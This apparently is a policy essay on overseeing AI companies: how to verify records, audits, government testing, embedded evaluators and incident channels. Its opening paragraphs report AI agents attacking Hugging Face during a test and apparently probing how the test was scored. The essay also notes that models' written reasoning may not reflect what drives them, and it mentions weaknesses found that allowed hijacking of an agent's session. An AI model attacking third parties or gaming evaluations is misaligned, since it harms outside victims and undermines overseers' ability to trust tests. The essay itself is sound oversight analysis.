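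Hardwareluxx reported that the agents wanted the solutions to the test, but METR concluded from the records that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scoring worked. If METR is right, locking away the answers to prevent a repeat would not remove the agents' main motive. METR's conclusion is still an interpretation. The reasoning that a model writes down does not always match what drives its behaviour, so even a complete record cannot fully settle why the agents acted as they did.

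METR described its own investigation as brief. METR and Redwood have no legal right to OpenAI's records, so they depended on the company's cooperation and could not rule out omissions. The best available check is probably evidence from the victim, Hugging Face. It reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and a reviewer could look for each one in OpenAI's files. Any action without a match would point to a gap in OpenAI's files or in Hugging Face's reconstruction. This check covers only what the agents did to Hugging Face, so it would not reveal a second target that never noticed an attack.

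According to OpenAI's report, the attack took place on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI had the agents' messages the whole time but took a week to connect them to the attack. An inspector who confirmed that OpenAI kept good logs would have learned little about whether anyone was reading them.

The outside reports came out about six weeks after the attack. METR started its work in the last week before publication, which would have been impossible if OpenAI had deleted these records after 30 days, as it normally does with customers' API traffic. Reviews like this need an order to preserve records as soon as someone suspects an incident.

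### Testing by government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models under voluntary agreements with developers. The governments choose the testers, but each company decides whether to take part and what to share. Neither institute can fine a company or block a model's release based on these tests.

The arrangement has still produced useful results. OpenAI reported in 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. Companies are likely to act quickly when a weakness embarrasses them and takes little work to fix. A finding that a model was too dangerous to sell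 would be a harder test of the voluntary system.

In the same year, OpenAI gave the British institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models that refuse fewer requests, and the reasoning of its internal misuse monitors. The testers tried to get help with biological weapons and could see how the monitors judged their attempts. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports.

This approach avoids most of the privacy problem, because the testers wrote the harmful prompts themselves and did not need to read customers' conversations. They could also count what the monitor missed, as in other controlled tests. However, such a test shows only how a monitor performs when the company lends it out. An inspector would need the log to check whether the company runs the same monitor on all its customers' traffic.

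### Audits and the White House accord

American states are turning to private auditors. SB 315 in Illinois provides for annual audits, and California's approach includes a registry of auditors. Both resemble financial audits more than nuclear inspections.

An auditor who visits once a year can check whether a company followed its written safety policy, trained its reviewers and recorded their decisions. But if the company keeps ordinary conversations for only 30 days, the auditor will find them from only about 8% of the year. A company that switched off a monitor in March and restored it in April could have no prompts from that period by December. The auditor would need longer-lasting records, such as daily totals of scored requests and a tamper-proof history of changes to the monitor.

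The other weakness is that an auditor who depends on a company for next year's work has a reason not to upset it. A registry can exclude unqualified firms, but the problem remains if the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. A regulator could assign auditors instead. It could also review a sample of their work, as the United States has done with the auditors of public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The EU avoids this problem because the Commission appoints its own experts, but it has to find people who can do the work on a public budget.

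The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker than either. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and other reports, it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and unenforceable in court. An auditor would see what the company agreed to show, and the company could decide what to do about any problems the auditor found.

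The accord may still have some effect, because a board committee that receives a critical report in writing can't easily claim later that it did not know of the problems. That could matter in a lawsuit after an accident. Outsiders may never see the report, however, since the accord gives the public no right to it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In a September 2026 essay on slowing AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting third-party evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Evaluators inside a company could follow a test while it is running and question the engineers in person, whereas METR had to reconstruct the July incident afterwards.

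American inspectors at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk had a treaty right to be there, whereas embedded evaluators at AI companies have only the company's promise. The evaluators' independence therefore depends largely on the terms they work under. An evaluator is closer to a consultant than to an inspector if the company must approve what they publish or can dismiss them without a reason.

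Outside evaluators' access to customers' conversations would also need a rule. The companies have just spent months building systems that keep their own employees from reading many customers' data, and it would be odd to give an outsider more access than the staff have. An evaluator could still check much of the monitoring without that access, for example with scripted test attacks, and would need the conversations only to check whether staff judged real flags correctly.

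The promise addresses one problem that the EU's powers leave open. If the AI Act turns out not to cover internal tests, an embedded evaluator may be the only outsider able to see a model misbehave before its release. The evaluator could not impose a fine, but could perhaps warn a regulator that can, if the agreement with the company allowed it.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

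The US and China announced their dialogue and incident channel on 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, and planned another exchange by November. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

An incident channel could prevent some misunderstandings. If an American company's agents attacked a Chinese hospital during a test gone wrong, the US government could tell China that it was an accident before China concluded that the attack was deliberate. But China currently has no way to check such a claim. American officials themselves might not know whose agents they were for several days, given how long OpenAI took to recognise its own agents in July.

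According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, Virkkunen has said that the EU is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, partly because incidents like the attack on Hugging Face often cross borders. The open letter calls on the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed.
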